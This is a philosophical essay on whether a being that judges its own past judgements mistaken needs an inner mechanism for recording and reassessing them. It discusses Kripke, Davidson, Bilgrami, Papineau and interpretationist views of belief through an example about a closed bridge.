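# Does a being that judges its own past judgements mistaken need an internal mechanism for storing and reassessing them?

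## What does it mean to judge one's own past judgement mistaken?

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a being has whenever it takes something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A judgement is an act or output by which a being takes something to be so, such as glancing at the desk and saying "the mug is there". Judgements, unlike wishes, can be mistaken. If the mug is in the sink, someone who judges that it is on the desk has made a mistake, while someone who merely wants it on the desk has not.

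Many philosophers think that this liability to error is part of what makes a state a belief. This idea, which can be called the normativity requirement, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, it must be possible for a believer's judgements to be mistaken by a standard that binds the believer. The strong form adds that the believer must itself be able to find them mistaken. The strong form raises the question of whether the believer needs an internal mechanism. Finding an old judgement mistaken seems to involve keeping the judgement, looking it up and checking it, so it is natural to suppose that any being able to do this has something inside it that carries out those steps. Philosophers who think that having a mind is a matter of how a being behaves, or would behave, have reason to doubt this.

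### Ana and the bridge

At eight in the morning, Ana tells Ben that the bridge is closed. At noon she tells him, "I was wrong this morning." Several similar things could have happened at noon instead.

At noon, Ana might have said only "the bridge is open". That would be replacement, which means giving a new answer without judging the old one. A faulty road sign that flickers between OPEN and CLOSED does the same. Someone who heard only Ana's noon remark could not tell from it that she had ever said anything else.

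Ana might instead have given up her belief that the bridge was closed because she saw cars crossing it. This is revision on new evidence, which is more than replacement because the evidence explains the change. But she has still changed her mind about the bridge, and what she said at eight may have been true. If a repair crew reopened the bridge at eleven, she is right to revise her belief, but "I was wrong this morning" would be false.

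Now suppose that the bridge was open all day and that Ana finds this out. She can then reason as follows:

1. The bridge was open at eight.
2. At eight I judged that it was closed.
3. So my judgement at eight was mistaken.

Revising her belief gets Ana only as far as line 1. If she had no memory of talking to Ben, she could be certain of line 1 and never reach line 3. Line 2 is about Ana herself, so she can't learn it by looking at the bridge.

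Line 3 expresses self-correction, which is judging that an earlier judgement of one's own was mistaken. The correction can itself be wrong. If the bridge really was closed at eight and Ana has now been listening to a confused neighbour, she has still corrected herself, though badly. She does have to take the earlier judgement as her own. If she finds an unsigned note saying "bridge closed", fails to recognise her own handwriting and remarks that whoever wrote it was wrong, she is assessing a judgement that happens to be hers in the same way she might assess one of Ben's. The simplest way for a judgement to be mistaken is for it to be false, but Ana could also find fault with hers if it was true only by luck, because she had read a notice about a different bridge.

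Finally, Ana might add, "I was reading yesterday's notice," which explains why she went wrong. People often reach the verdict without having an explanation ("I was wrong, and I can't think why"). Taken alone, the remark about the notice explains why she judged as she did but doesn't imply that her judgement was false. It explains a mistake only given the verdict that she was wrong.

Self-correction and the explanation of error are therefore about the earlier judgement, while replacement and revision are about the bridge. This difference is easy to miss because a being that revises well will often look as though it is learning from its mistakes. The difference affects how demanding a theory of belief is. Helton and Flores, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that believing entails the capacity to update one's beliefs rationally. That appears to be a capacity for revision,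 which a being could have without meeting the strong form of the normativity requirement.

Ana's words do not settle which of these has happened. She might say "I was wrong" to end an argument while privately sure that she was right. Her saying it is good evidence of self-correction, but the dispute is about what self-correction is.

### Record, retrieval and assessment

Self-correction seems to need a mechanism with three distinct functions: recording an earlier judgement, retrieving it and assessing it. A record is anything, inside or outside the being, whose condition depends on which earlier judgement the being made. A trace in Ana's memory is a record of her morning judgement, and so is the text message she sent to a colleague at five past eight. Retrieval is using a record to find out what the earlier judgement was. Assessment is comparing that judgement with evidence or a standard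 and reaching a verdict as a result of the comparison.

A familiar picture of belief already includes something like the first two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs. On this picture, Kai has stored a representation, an inner item that stands for the fact, and retrieves it when it is needed. Philosophers who take such stored items to be central to belief are called representationalists. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), whose author favours a rival view, describes representationalism as probably the dominant model in recent academic philosophy.

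A store of beliefs need not include a record of past judgements, however. Suppose Ana's store contains "the bridge is closed". She then sees the traffic, and the entry changes to "the bridge is open". Her store is now accurate, but it may contain no sign that the entry was ever different. So even if representationalists are right about belief, they need a further argument to show that a believer keeps track of what it used to think.

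Each job can also be left undone while another is done. The text message may sit unread on the colleague's phone, so that there is a record but no retrieval. Ana may scroll back to the message, see what she said, and take Ben's word that it was wrong. She has then retrieved her judgement and reached a verdict on it without making her own comparison. Or suppose she learns that the newspaper from which she took all that morning's travel news was a hoax edition in which every item was false. She can conclude that whatever she judged on the basis of it was mistaken, though she cannot recall a single item. Someone might deny that one of these cases is self-correction in the full sense, but that would be a claim about one particular job and would need its own defence.

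Where past judgements are stored and reassessed is a separate question. Ana may keep her record on a phone but assess it in her head. The claim that self-correction needs a record is weaker than the claim that it needs an inner record, and some arguments for the stronger claim support only the weaker one.

### Does thinking require a particular inner organisation?

The disagreement about Ana reflects a more general one about whether a being must have particular sorts of internal organisation to count as a thinker. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, divides philosophers of mind by their answer to this question. "Internal" here means internal to whatever the being thinks with, which need not be inside its body. For example, a robot might think using a distant computer that it reaches by radio.

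Cameron imagines explorers who land on a planet called Analog, where they talk and trade with the inhabitants and come to regard them as friends. Then a scientist looks inside an inhabitant's head and finds nothing like the workings of a human brain, perhaps not even any physical regularity that matches the behaviour. Philosophers in the "No" camp can say that this discovery changes nothing. Materialists in the "Yes" camp seem bound to say that the explorers were wrong about their friends, who never had a thought. Cameron finds that conclusion implausible and unfair, and counts avoiding it as one attraction of answering "No". She adds that children learn words such as "think" and "want" from what people do, and that our knowledge of one another's minds ought not to depend on what neuroscience finds. She does not claim that any of this is conclusive.

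One example from the "Yes" camp comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, in which a man named Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once an observer knows the method, the brilliance of the moves is no longer evidence of any intelligence in Jones. Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. ("Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.) On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be thinking and the other not. Block's main argument uses an imagined lookup-table machine, which picks every reply from a stored list of complete sensible conversations.

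Block claims that some kinds of processing cannot amount to thought, but his psychologism does not require all thinkers to share one kind. He describes Martians who behave just as humans do but whose minds work as if an engineer had made different choices. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Someone could therefore accept psychologism and still doubt that self-correction requires a store of past judgements.

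Functionalists hold that what makes a state a belief or a pain is the role it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines that role as the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. In a simplified version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. The state's material doesn't matter, just as a hard drive can be plastic or steel as long as it works. A functionalist account of Ana's self-correction might mention a state that her morning judgement left behind and that combined with the evidence at noon to cause the verdict. That sounds like a "Yes" answer, and Cameron puts at least some functionalists in the "Yes" camp, namely those who treat the inner causal organisation as important in its own right. But the label "functionalist" applies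 both to Fodor, who believes in an inner language of thought, and, on some accounts, to Dennett, whom Cameron puts in the "No" camp.

Philosophical behaviourists hold that a being can judge its past judgements mistaken without an internal mechanism for storing and reassessing them. They take statements about the mind to be statements about dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to ascribe a belief to someone is to characterise what the person might do, not to report an internal state. "Amelia is thirsty" would mean roughly that Amelia will drink if someone offers her water. The standard objection is that a mental state leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Gene may believe that it is about to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because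 he enjoys getting wet. Any description of what someone who expects rain will do has to mention what else that person believes and wants, so statements about the mind can never be fully translated into statements about behaviour. Some philosophers also worry that a belief, unlike a bare disposition, is a commitment its holder is answerable for.

Interpretationists keep the behaviourist's focus on behaviour but give up translating claims about the mind into claims about behaviour. On their view, a being has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour in its surroundings gives it. Dennett's version is based on prediction. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food, saying that she believes a hurricane may be coming picks out a pattern that a physicist's description of her movements would miss. Davidson's version is based on whether an interpreter,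 starting from nothing, could make sense of what a speaker says and does. In both versions, the interpreter assumes that the subject is at least somewhat rational and ascribes many beliefs and desires together, since they have to fit one another as well as the behaviour. Cameron points out that an interpretationist can accept that each thought is identical with some brain state, as long as what makes it that thought is its connection with the subject's surroundings and behaviour.

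Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, formulates interpretationism as the view that someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. Byrne notes that we could let the interpreter know certain inner facts, such as that the subject is a hollow shell controlled from Mars, if those facts ought to count against a belief. Dennett and Davidson think the interpreter doesn't need to look inside the subject's head. Interpretationism belongs in the "No" camp only in this pure form.

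The claim that Ana now judges her morning judgement mistaken is a mental ascription, meaning that it attributes a mental state to her. An interpretationist would base it on what she does: she messages the colleague she sent the long way round, stops trusting the notice by the road, and tells Ben what happened when he asks. Everyone can agree that the ascription is defeasible, meaning that further evidence could overturn it. If Ana spends the evening insisting that the bridge was closed at eight after all, her noon remark starts to look like politeness. The camps disagree about what kind of evidence could overturn the ascription. A pure interpretationist would allow only facts about her behaviour and circumstances, including what she would have done had things gone differently. Someone in the "Yes" camp thinks facts about the inner process could also overturn it, even if all her actual and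 possible behaviour supported it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Whether self-correction requires an inner mechanism is a separate question from whether the right behaviour, actual and potential, is sufficient for it.

Neither camp's general position settles both questions. A philosopher might think that every thinker needs some inner organisation, such as a language of thought, but not that it must include a store of old judgements. Cameron also describes a fence-sitting view, on which a being counts as a thinker because an interpreter could identify at least some of its thoughts, while its inner organisation may help to determine others that no interpreter could identify. Someone who holds this view could accept from Ana's behaviour that she thinks, but still want to know what went on inside her at noon before accepting that she corrected herself.

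An inner record might also be necessary only in the sense that, given the laws of nature, nothing could behave as Ana does over a lifetime without one. That would matter to an engineer, but it would not show that a record is part of what self-correction is. Cameron counts the corresponding claim about thought as compatible with a "No" answer, because it concerns what it takes to produce the behaviour, and our concept of thought could still imply nothing about the inner workings.

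If the right behaviour is sufficient for self-correction, and some being could produce that behaviour without an inner mechanism for storing and reassessing its judgements, then self-correction does not require the mechanism. But even if the mechanism is unnecessary, behaviour might not be sufficient, because self-correction might also require something else, such as a certain kind of history or conscious experience.

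## Why is a belief thought to be more than a disposition to behave?

At eight Ana believed that the bridge was closed. A behaviourist would say that she had certain tendencies, such as to take the long way round and to warn people. By noon she had lost those tendencies. Losing a tendency doesn't show that there was anything false about it. But Ana's belief was false, and many philosophers think that a description of her tendencies, however long, leaves this out. They think that a belief must be subject to a standard, which is the weak form of the normativity requirement.

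It is easy to confuse this requirement with the more ordinary point that we can be wrong about what somebody believes.

### Ben's mistakes and Ana's

Someone who calls mental ascription defeasible might mean either that the ascription can be mistaken or that the ascribed belief can be. When Ana says that the bridge is closed, Ben ascribes to her the belief that it is closed. If he then learns that she was practising a line for a play, he has to withdraw the ascription, because she never had the belief. If he instead drives past and sees that the bridge is open, he was still right about what Ana believed, but her belief was false.

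We can have reason to withdraw an ascription of a mental state even if that state could never be mistaken. Ben might see Ana rubbing her forehead, conclude that she has a headache, and withdraw that conclusion when he learns that she was wiping off paint. He was wrong about the headache, but a headache isn't right or wrong about anything. So an interpretationist who says that every mental ascription is defeasible hasn't yet explained how a belief can be mistaken.

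The fact that a being's judgements can be mistaken does not imply that the being can find this out. If a dog believes that its bone is under the tree, but Ben has moved the bone, the dog's belief is false whether or not the dog could ever think that it had been wrong. (Davidson, who held that a believer must grasp the possibility of error, would deny that the dog has beliefs at all.) In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Zangwill (2009) thinks that being subject to rational norms is essential to having a belief, but that a believer need not meet those norms or even be disposed to meet them.

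However, the weak requirement involves more than the possibility of error. A thermometer can be accurate or inaccurate, but Engel (2000) points out in *Wherein Lies the Normative Dimension in Meaning and Mental Content?* that we can still give a purely factual account of it. Nobody thinks the thermometer is answerable for its reading. Under the weak requirement, a believer is answerable in some way, and this is the part that needs an argument.

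### Kripke's argument from error

The best-known argument that dispositions cannot supply a standard comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Ben asks Ana for 68 + 57, and that all the numbers she has added before were smaller than 57. If she means addition by "plus", she ought to answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that she means addition. Her past sums are equally consistent with "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she may have meant quus all along.

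A natural reply is that Ana is disposed to say 125 and not 5. Kripke's main objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Ana regularly forgets to carry, she might add 8 and 7, write down the 5, drop the 1, add 6 and 5, and announce 115. Or some quirk might dispose her to answer 5 to this particular question. In either case, if she means addition, she still ought to say 125.

To see the difficulty, write f(x, y) for the result of the function that Ana means, and d(x, y) for the answer that she is disposed to give. She is disposed to make a mistake about x and y when

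d(x, y) ≠ f(x, y).

On the simplest dispositional theory, the function she means, f, is whichever function matches the answers she is disposed to give, d. Since f and d are then the same function, she is not disposed to give a wrong answer for any pair of numbers. On this theory, someone who always forgets to carry makes no mistakes, because she correctly calculates a function that nobody else uses.

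A defender of dispositions can reply that only some of them count, such as those Ana would show when rested and attentive. Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, thinks that having a concept involves a disposition to conform to basic rational requirements, and that irrationality occurs when something interferes with that disposition. Ana might be disposed to add correctly but be too tired to do it, just as a fragile glass doesn't break when packed in foam. This seems right for a slip at the end of a long day, but it is harder to apply to someone who forgets to carry every time. We would have to say that her forgetting interferes with a disposition to add, rather than being part of a disposition to do something else, and it's not obvious what would make that true unless we already knew what she meant. Kripke similarly objects that if we define ideal conditions as those in which she would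 give the sum, we have assumed that she means addition.

Another suggestion is that the answer that counts is the one Ana would settle on after other people had corrected her. Kripke replies that some people never learn, and that others could talk someone out of a right answer as well as a wrong one. So a disposition to change one's answer when challenged is not enough for self-correction.

I think the argument succeeds against the simplest theory, but its conclusion is limited. Calvin Normore, commenting on Bilgrami's work, notes that even if Kripke has shown that a rule is not simply a disposition, following a rule could still require acting on a disposition. The argument also supports only the weak form of the normativity requirement, because Ana's 115 is wrong even if she will never be able to see why.

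### Seeming right and being right

Kripke took his argument from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man has nothing to go by except his impression that this is the same sensation again, and checking one impression against another is no more use than buying a second copy of a newspaper to confirm what the first one says. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

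The same thought applies to Ana. Suppose her judgement about the bridge could be wrong only when it didn't seem right to her. It seemed right at eight, so it was right at eight. By noon it no longer seems right, but she has only changed her mind, and "I was wrong this morning" is false. For her to have been mistaken, how things seemed to her at eight must have differed from how they were.

Some readers of Wittgenstein think that only a community can supply the difference between seeming right and being right. On the view that Engel describes, speakers and thinkers must be able to conform to public standards, and no further fact about an individual's dispositions settles what is correct. But communities also make mistakes. If everyone in Ana's town forgets to carry, 115 is still not the sum of 68 and 57. The town's answers give a standard for judging Ana's, but we can still ask what makes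 the town's answers correct. In any case, the difference requires only that what seems right to Ana can differ from what is right, and she need not be able to tell when it does.

### Who holds a believer to its commitments?

If dispositions don't supply the standard, perhaps a belief is itself a kind of commitment. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, argues that words such as "belief" and "desire" are ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, or it may be the thought that one ought to smoke, and someone who has both is in two states. Beliefs can likewise be dispositions or commitments. If Ana believes there is a table in front of her, she is committed to believing that there is something in front of her and that running into it would hurt, even if she doesn't believe these things.

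A commitment differs from a disposition in that people can repeatedly fall short of it and still have it. If a glass survives a drop onto stone in normal conditions, by contrast, we start to doubt that it was fragile. Bilgrami requires only that people be ready to accept criticism and try to do better once they become aware of the failure. His example is someone who sincerely says that she is healthy while her friends can see that she is anxious about her health. Bilgrami thinks she is committed to the claim that she is healthy, though she isn't living up to that commitment, and also has a belief that she is ill, which she is unaware of. A simpler explanation would be that she is wrong about what she believes.

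On this account the believer's own commitment sets the standard. Her friends may be the ones who notice the failure, but she has to be able to accept the criticism. Bilgrami also argues that she must know what her commitments are, since she can't try to live up to something she doesn't know she has. That brings him close to the strong form of the normativity requirement. But living up to a commitment isn't quite self-correction. The woman in his example would keep her belief that she is healthy and find fault with her anxious behaviour, whereas Ana finds fault with the belief and drops it. Zangwill calls norms "horizontal" when they concern how a person's attitudes fit one another, and calls relations between an attitude and the world, such as truth, "vertical". Ana's attitudes at eight may have fitted one another perfectly, but her mistake was vertical because her belief was false.

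Isaac Levi, who worked on the logic of belief change, distinguishes commitment from performance. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), he treats a state of full belief as an undertaking, something like a vow, to believe everything that follows logically from it. No one can fulfil this undertaking completely. Suppose that at eight Ana believes that the bridge is closed and that the number 9 bus can't run when it is. She is committed to believing that the bus won't come, but she goes to the stop and waits. When she realises that the bus won't come, her performance improves, but her commitments don't change until she learns at noon that the bridge is open.

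On Levi's account, a believer takes on a commitment that sets the standard it must meet, and logic determines how far that commitment extends. A believer who falls short must try to do better, but Levi allows help from training, therapy and devices outside the head. A friend could point out the failure. So the believer is responsible for the failure but doesn't need an inner process that detects it.

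Robert Brandom gives other people a larger role. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes talk as a practice in which participants keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. When Ana says that the bridge is closed, Ben can attribute to her a commitment to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that cars can't cross. He can also ask whether she is entitled to it. If he knows that she was reading yesterday's notice, he will count her as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. If he has just driven over the bridge, he will take her to be committed to something false. Ben can do all this before Ana has any doubts about her claim.

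Other people can therefore keep the standard and do the checking, and their score is a record outside Ana. But as Engel explains, Brandom's speakers also have to keep track of their own commitments, as well as other people's. When Ana says "I was wrong this morning", she is correcting her earlier claim, as Ben could already have done. This account fits self-correction rather well, and makes it a special case of correcting people.

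Scorekeeping involves taking people to have commitments, which looks like having beliefs about them. Brandom tries to avoid assuming such beliefs by starting with a willingness to impose sanctions, which in the simplest case could be a disposition to punish. But a community could be disposed to punish the wrong people, so Kripke's problem returns. According to Mölder's *Mind Re-ascribed* (2018), Brandom responds by appealing to an outside interpreter who works out which norms the community has. If that's right, the scorekeepers don't supply the standard on their own.

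### Is readiness to do better just another disposition?

A more direct worry about Bilgrami's account is that readiness to accept criticism and try to do better sounds like a disposition. It is second-order, because it concerns how a person responds to failures in her other dispositions, but a behaviourist could still include it in a description of how she would behave.

Bilgrami allows that characterising a commitment may involve second-order dispositions, but he denies that this reduces commitments to dispositions. His general argument against such reductions starts from G. E. Moore's "open question". Someone can sensibly ask, "I have all these dispositions to do it, but ought I to do it?" If having a commitment simply meant having the dispositions, the question would be no more sensible than asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

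The obvious response is that commitments might be dispositions even if the words differ in meaning, just as water is H₂O although "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Bilgrami has a second step for this:

1. Someone could deny that a commitment is a certain set of dispositions without being irrational, even if the two are identical.
2. To explain why the denial is not irrational, we have to give the word for the commitment a sense as well as a reference.
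3. If that sense expresses something that is not a natural property, the attempt at reduction has failed.
4. If it expresses a natural property, we are again defining the commitment in natural terms, and the open question applies again.

Calvin Normore questions the second line in his comments in the same symposium. He says we can understand "Cicero is not Octavian" without supposing that either name has a sense. He also doubts Bilgrami's assumption that Moore and Kripke were making the same point.

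The open question seems to arise for readiness too. Ana could be disposed to apologise and try harder whenever anyone criticises her, and still wonder whether the criticism was fair. If she apologises as readily for right answers as for wrong ones, her readiness doesn't look like a commitment to the truth about anything. To exclude this case, we have to say that she is ready to accept criticism for falling short, and "falling short" presupposes the standard. That is a reason to think that readiness doesn't explain the standard, but not that having the readiness takes more than dispositions, and on Bilgrami's own account the readiness is enough for us to attribute the commitment.

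### Papineau on mistakes without norms

Everyone so far has assumed that Ana in some sense ought to give the right answer. David Papineau thinks this doesn't follow from her being able to give a wrong one. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he compares truth to the speed of a car. People may want fast cars and true beliefs, but speed and truth are just properties that cars and beliefs can have. On his view, we ought to judge truly only when doing so has some moral or personal value.

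In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. John feels well, doesn't take the test, and still believes he is free of it. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong if his belief makes no practical difference to anybody. He accepts that the belief is unjustified, but compares this to calling a chess move the best one. If you don't care about winning, and winning would upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to make the best move.

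Papineau can accept that Ana may be disposed to err, because he favours a theory on which evolution and learning have given beliefs the function of tracking certain conditions, and a belief is false when its condition doesn't obtain. This function depends on history, so it can differ from what Ana is now disposed to say. Nor does having a function imply an "ought". In Papineau and Tanney's paper, he remarks that knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, which is no reason to hit anyone. He admits that his case depends on some theory of this kind being correct. A follower of Kripke will doubt that history settles whether Ana means plus or quus, and this is largely what the two sides disagree about.

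Papineau also distinguishes being subject to a norm from being sensitive to it. He can allow that all believers ought to pursue the truth, perhaps for moral reasons, so his opponents need the stronger claim that someone has beliefs only if the norm affects how they think. In reply, he imagines "schmelievers", whose inner states respond to perception and guide action as ours do. Their society has no general requirement that these states be true, and no individual is sensitive to one. We might refuse to call these states beliefs, but Papineau argues that this would be a fact about our practice and wouldn't show that the schmelievers were doing anything wrong.

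If he is right, Ana can still conclude at noon that her judgement was false, but she has found herself at fault only if something depended on it. Something did, because her colleague took the longer route. Self-correction could then still be possible even if the weak requirement, which refers to a binding standard, turned out to be too strong.

In one respect, a norm of truth may be easier to apply to past judgements than to present ones. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, whose objection Papineau discusses, point out that nobody can directly follow a norm such as "believe this only if it is true". You would first have to settle whether it was true, and by then you would already have the belief. Papineau accepts this, but says the norm can still guide us indirectly, through advice such as consulting experts. The problem concerns judgements we are still making, though. By noon Ana has settled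 that the bridge was open at eight, so if she knows what she judged earlier, she can apply the norm to that judgement without circularity.

### Does ascribing a belief require norms?

Interpretationists disagree about whether norms are essential. On Mölder's version, to have a belief is to be "canonically ascribable" as having it, which roughly means that the proper principles of ascription would ascribe it. Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, replies that this leaves out what is most important. He thinks that believers are essentially beings we can judge right or wrong about how things are, and that a theory which doesn't explain why we may judge them is a theory of belief in name only. We ascribe beliefs partly to decide whom to rely on and whom to blame. He also suggests that people are as rational as they are largely because others have trained them to be, so that interpretation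 produces rationality more than it presupposes it.

Beisecker also says that we generally don't ascribe full-blooded mental activity to simple artefacts and organisms that never acknowledge responsibility to the norms we hold them to, at least by adjusting their responses after repeated failures. This condition on believers is more demanding than the weak requirement but less demanding than the strong one, because a creature could adjust its responses by replacement alone, without ever judging an earlier response mistaken.

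Mölder grants that people hold one another to account and that ascriptions have normative consequences, but he denies that the mind is normative in itself. He thinks the principles of ascription are like the advice "If you want to finish your draft this week, start now", which is about how to get something you may or may not want. They set out what to take into account if you want to ascribe mental states. The appeal to correctness doesn't persuade him either, because calling a use of a word correct describes it as meeting a standard without telling anyone what to do.

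The natural objection is that we can't opt out of these principles, because a being that did would no longer count as a thinker. Mölder answers that this makes the principles constitutive, and that constitutive principles can't prescribe anything, because a prescription can be violated. An ascriber who departs from the canonical principles is not a canonical ascriber, so she hasn't violated a rule for canonical ascribers.

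Mölder's answer works better for Ben than for Ana. Engel distinguishes norms for ascribing thoughts from norms that would belong to the thoughts themselves, and Mölder's answer concerns the first kind. Ana can believe something false and still be a believer, so she can violate the requirement to believe truly. To dismiss that requirement, Mölder has to rely on his other claim, that a false belief merely fails to meet a standard. Beisecker would say that Ana is answerable for the failure.

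## Must every believer be able to recognise its own mistakes?

Ben can see that Ana's belief about the bridge is false even if she never does. But on the strong form of the normativity requirement, she couldn't have had that belief unless she could find her own judgements mistaken. Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for a requirement of this kind. He also held that only creatures with a language can meet it, and that dogs and babies therefore have no beliefs.

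### Davidson's argument

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), which appeared in Portuguese as Davidson's *Pensamento e fala* (2013), the main thesis is that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. As Cameron notes, he also says there that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken. "Rational Animals" (1982), which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, gives a fuller argument. Combining the two essays, we get:

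1. A creature has thoughts only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that what it believes may be false.
3. It understands this only if it has the concept of belief.
4. It has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
5. So a creature without a language has no thoughts.

"Thoughts" here include desires, hopes and intentions. Davidson puts belief first because the others depend on it. Even wondering whether a gun is loaded requires believing that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object.

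Line 2 is close to, but not the same as, the strong form of the normativity requirement. Ana may understand that some of what she believed last year was false, and so grasp the possibility of error, without being able to find any particular judgement mistaken. Line 2 also doesn't depend on line 4. Even if some animals without language had the concept of belief, a believer might still need that concept. Davidson requires only that a believer have the concept and apply it to some of its beliefs; he doesn't think that we reflect on everything we believe.

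Davidson introduces the argument with Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up into the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. A person could believe one without the other, but it's hard to say what would show whether a dog believes both. He also doubts that the dog could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

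He admits that these doubts suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. He also admits that we predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no better method. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict what one would do by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong about the missile.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that Davidson's interpretationism ought to count dogs as believers. Davidson wouldn't refuse to ascribe beliefs to a person who stayed silent, and dogs share much of the behaviour he would use as evidence. Evidence of belief can also be good without being conclusive, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although many people with rashes don't have it. To exclude dogs, Davidson has to identify something that belief requires and dogs lack, which he thinks is the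 idea of being wrong.

### What does surprise involve?

Davidson uses a simple case to support the inference from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. A loud bang could startle him whatever he believed, but he couldn't be surprised about the coin unless he had believed something about it. To be surprised, he says, he must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false. Merely losing the earlier belief isn't enough. On this account, being surprised about the coin involves self-correction.

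Davidson applies the same test to Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet whom Donald Weiss invented. Arthur hatches on Earth, has no language and never meets another creature, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a new kind of metal and finds that he can't hammer it flat. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thinks Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur really is surprised, he has reflective thoughts.

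But a failed expectation might explain surprise without any belief about an earlier belief. For example, when a customer scans a bag of flour at a supermarket self-service till, the till looks up what the bag should weigh and compares this with the reading from the scale. If the two differ, it stops and calls an assistant. The till compares two weights without assessing whether any of its own earlier states was false.

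The till wasn't surprised, but it isn't obvious that this is because it lacked a belief about a belief. A mismatch between what an animal expects and what it finds could make it stop, stare, search, feel a jolt and expect something different next time, which is much of what we ordinarily call surprise. In the case of the coin, the expectation and the finding would both be about the pocket. To conclude that he was wrong, Davidson also needs to know that he believed there was a coin, just as Ana had to know what she had judged at eight.

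Someone's next action could show whether they think the world has changed or their belief was false all along. If Ana finds her pocket empty, she may wonder whether the coin fell out or was never there. If she thinks it fell out, she looks on the floor. If she thinks it was never there, she has reason to distrust her memory of picking it up, and perhaps other memories from the same morning. A creature with only a failed expectation would have no reason to distinguish the two cases.

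Davidson could say that the animal is only startled, and reserve "surprise" for coming to think an earlier belief false. He would then need to show that every believer can be surprised in this sense. He points out that if he believes there is a coin in his pocket, something might happen to change his mind. That seems right, but changing one's mind requires only revising or replacing a belief, and he himself says that surprise involves a further step. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being liable to take that step, but he gives no separate argument for this. It is plausible that every believer can have its expectations fail, and that thinking "I was wrong" requires the concept of belief, but neither point establishes that every believer can think "I was wrong".

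Davidson says that much of the point of the concept of belief is that it applies to states which can be true or false. This explains why Ben, who ascribes beliefs to Ana, needs to grasp the difference between what she believes and what is so, but it doesn't follow that Ana needs to grasp it too. A doctor needs the concept of a fever to say that a child has one, but the child can have a fever without having the concept. Davidson thinks belief is different, because he takes it to require command of "the contrast between what is believed and what is the case". A creature might tell colours apart, learn, and improve its food supply without showing that it commands this contrast. But whether belief requires such command is the very point in dispute.

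### What is the concept of belief?

Roskies thinks Davidson's argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". She distinguishes several meanings of the phrase and asks whether, on any one of them, it is true both that believers need the concept and that the concept requires language.

On the most demanding reading, having the concept of belief means being able to pass a false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put a toy in a box and leave the room. Somebody moves the toy, and the experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must see that the puppet still believes the toy is in the box. Many psychologists think children can't do this until about age four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it's hard to deny that they have beliefs. So on this evidence,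 a believer doesn't need the concept.

Some psychologists think the usual tests are too hard for young children because they depend on language or on the ability to hold back a response. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) instead measured how long infants looked at an actor's behaviour, and their results suggest that fifteen-month-olds can take account of someone's false beliefs. If that's correct, having the concept of belief doesn't require sophisticated language. Roskies concludes that one step or the other in Davidson's argument fails, whichever group of psychologists is right.

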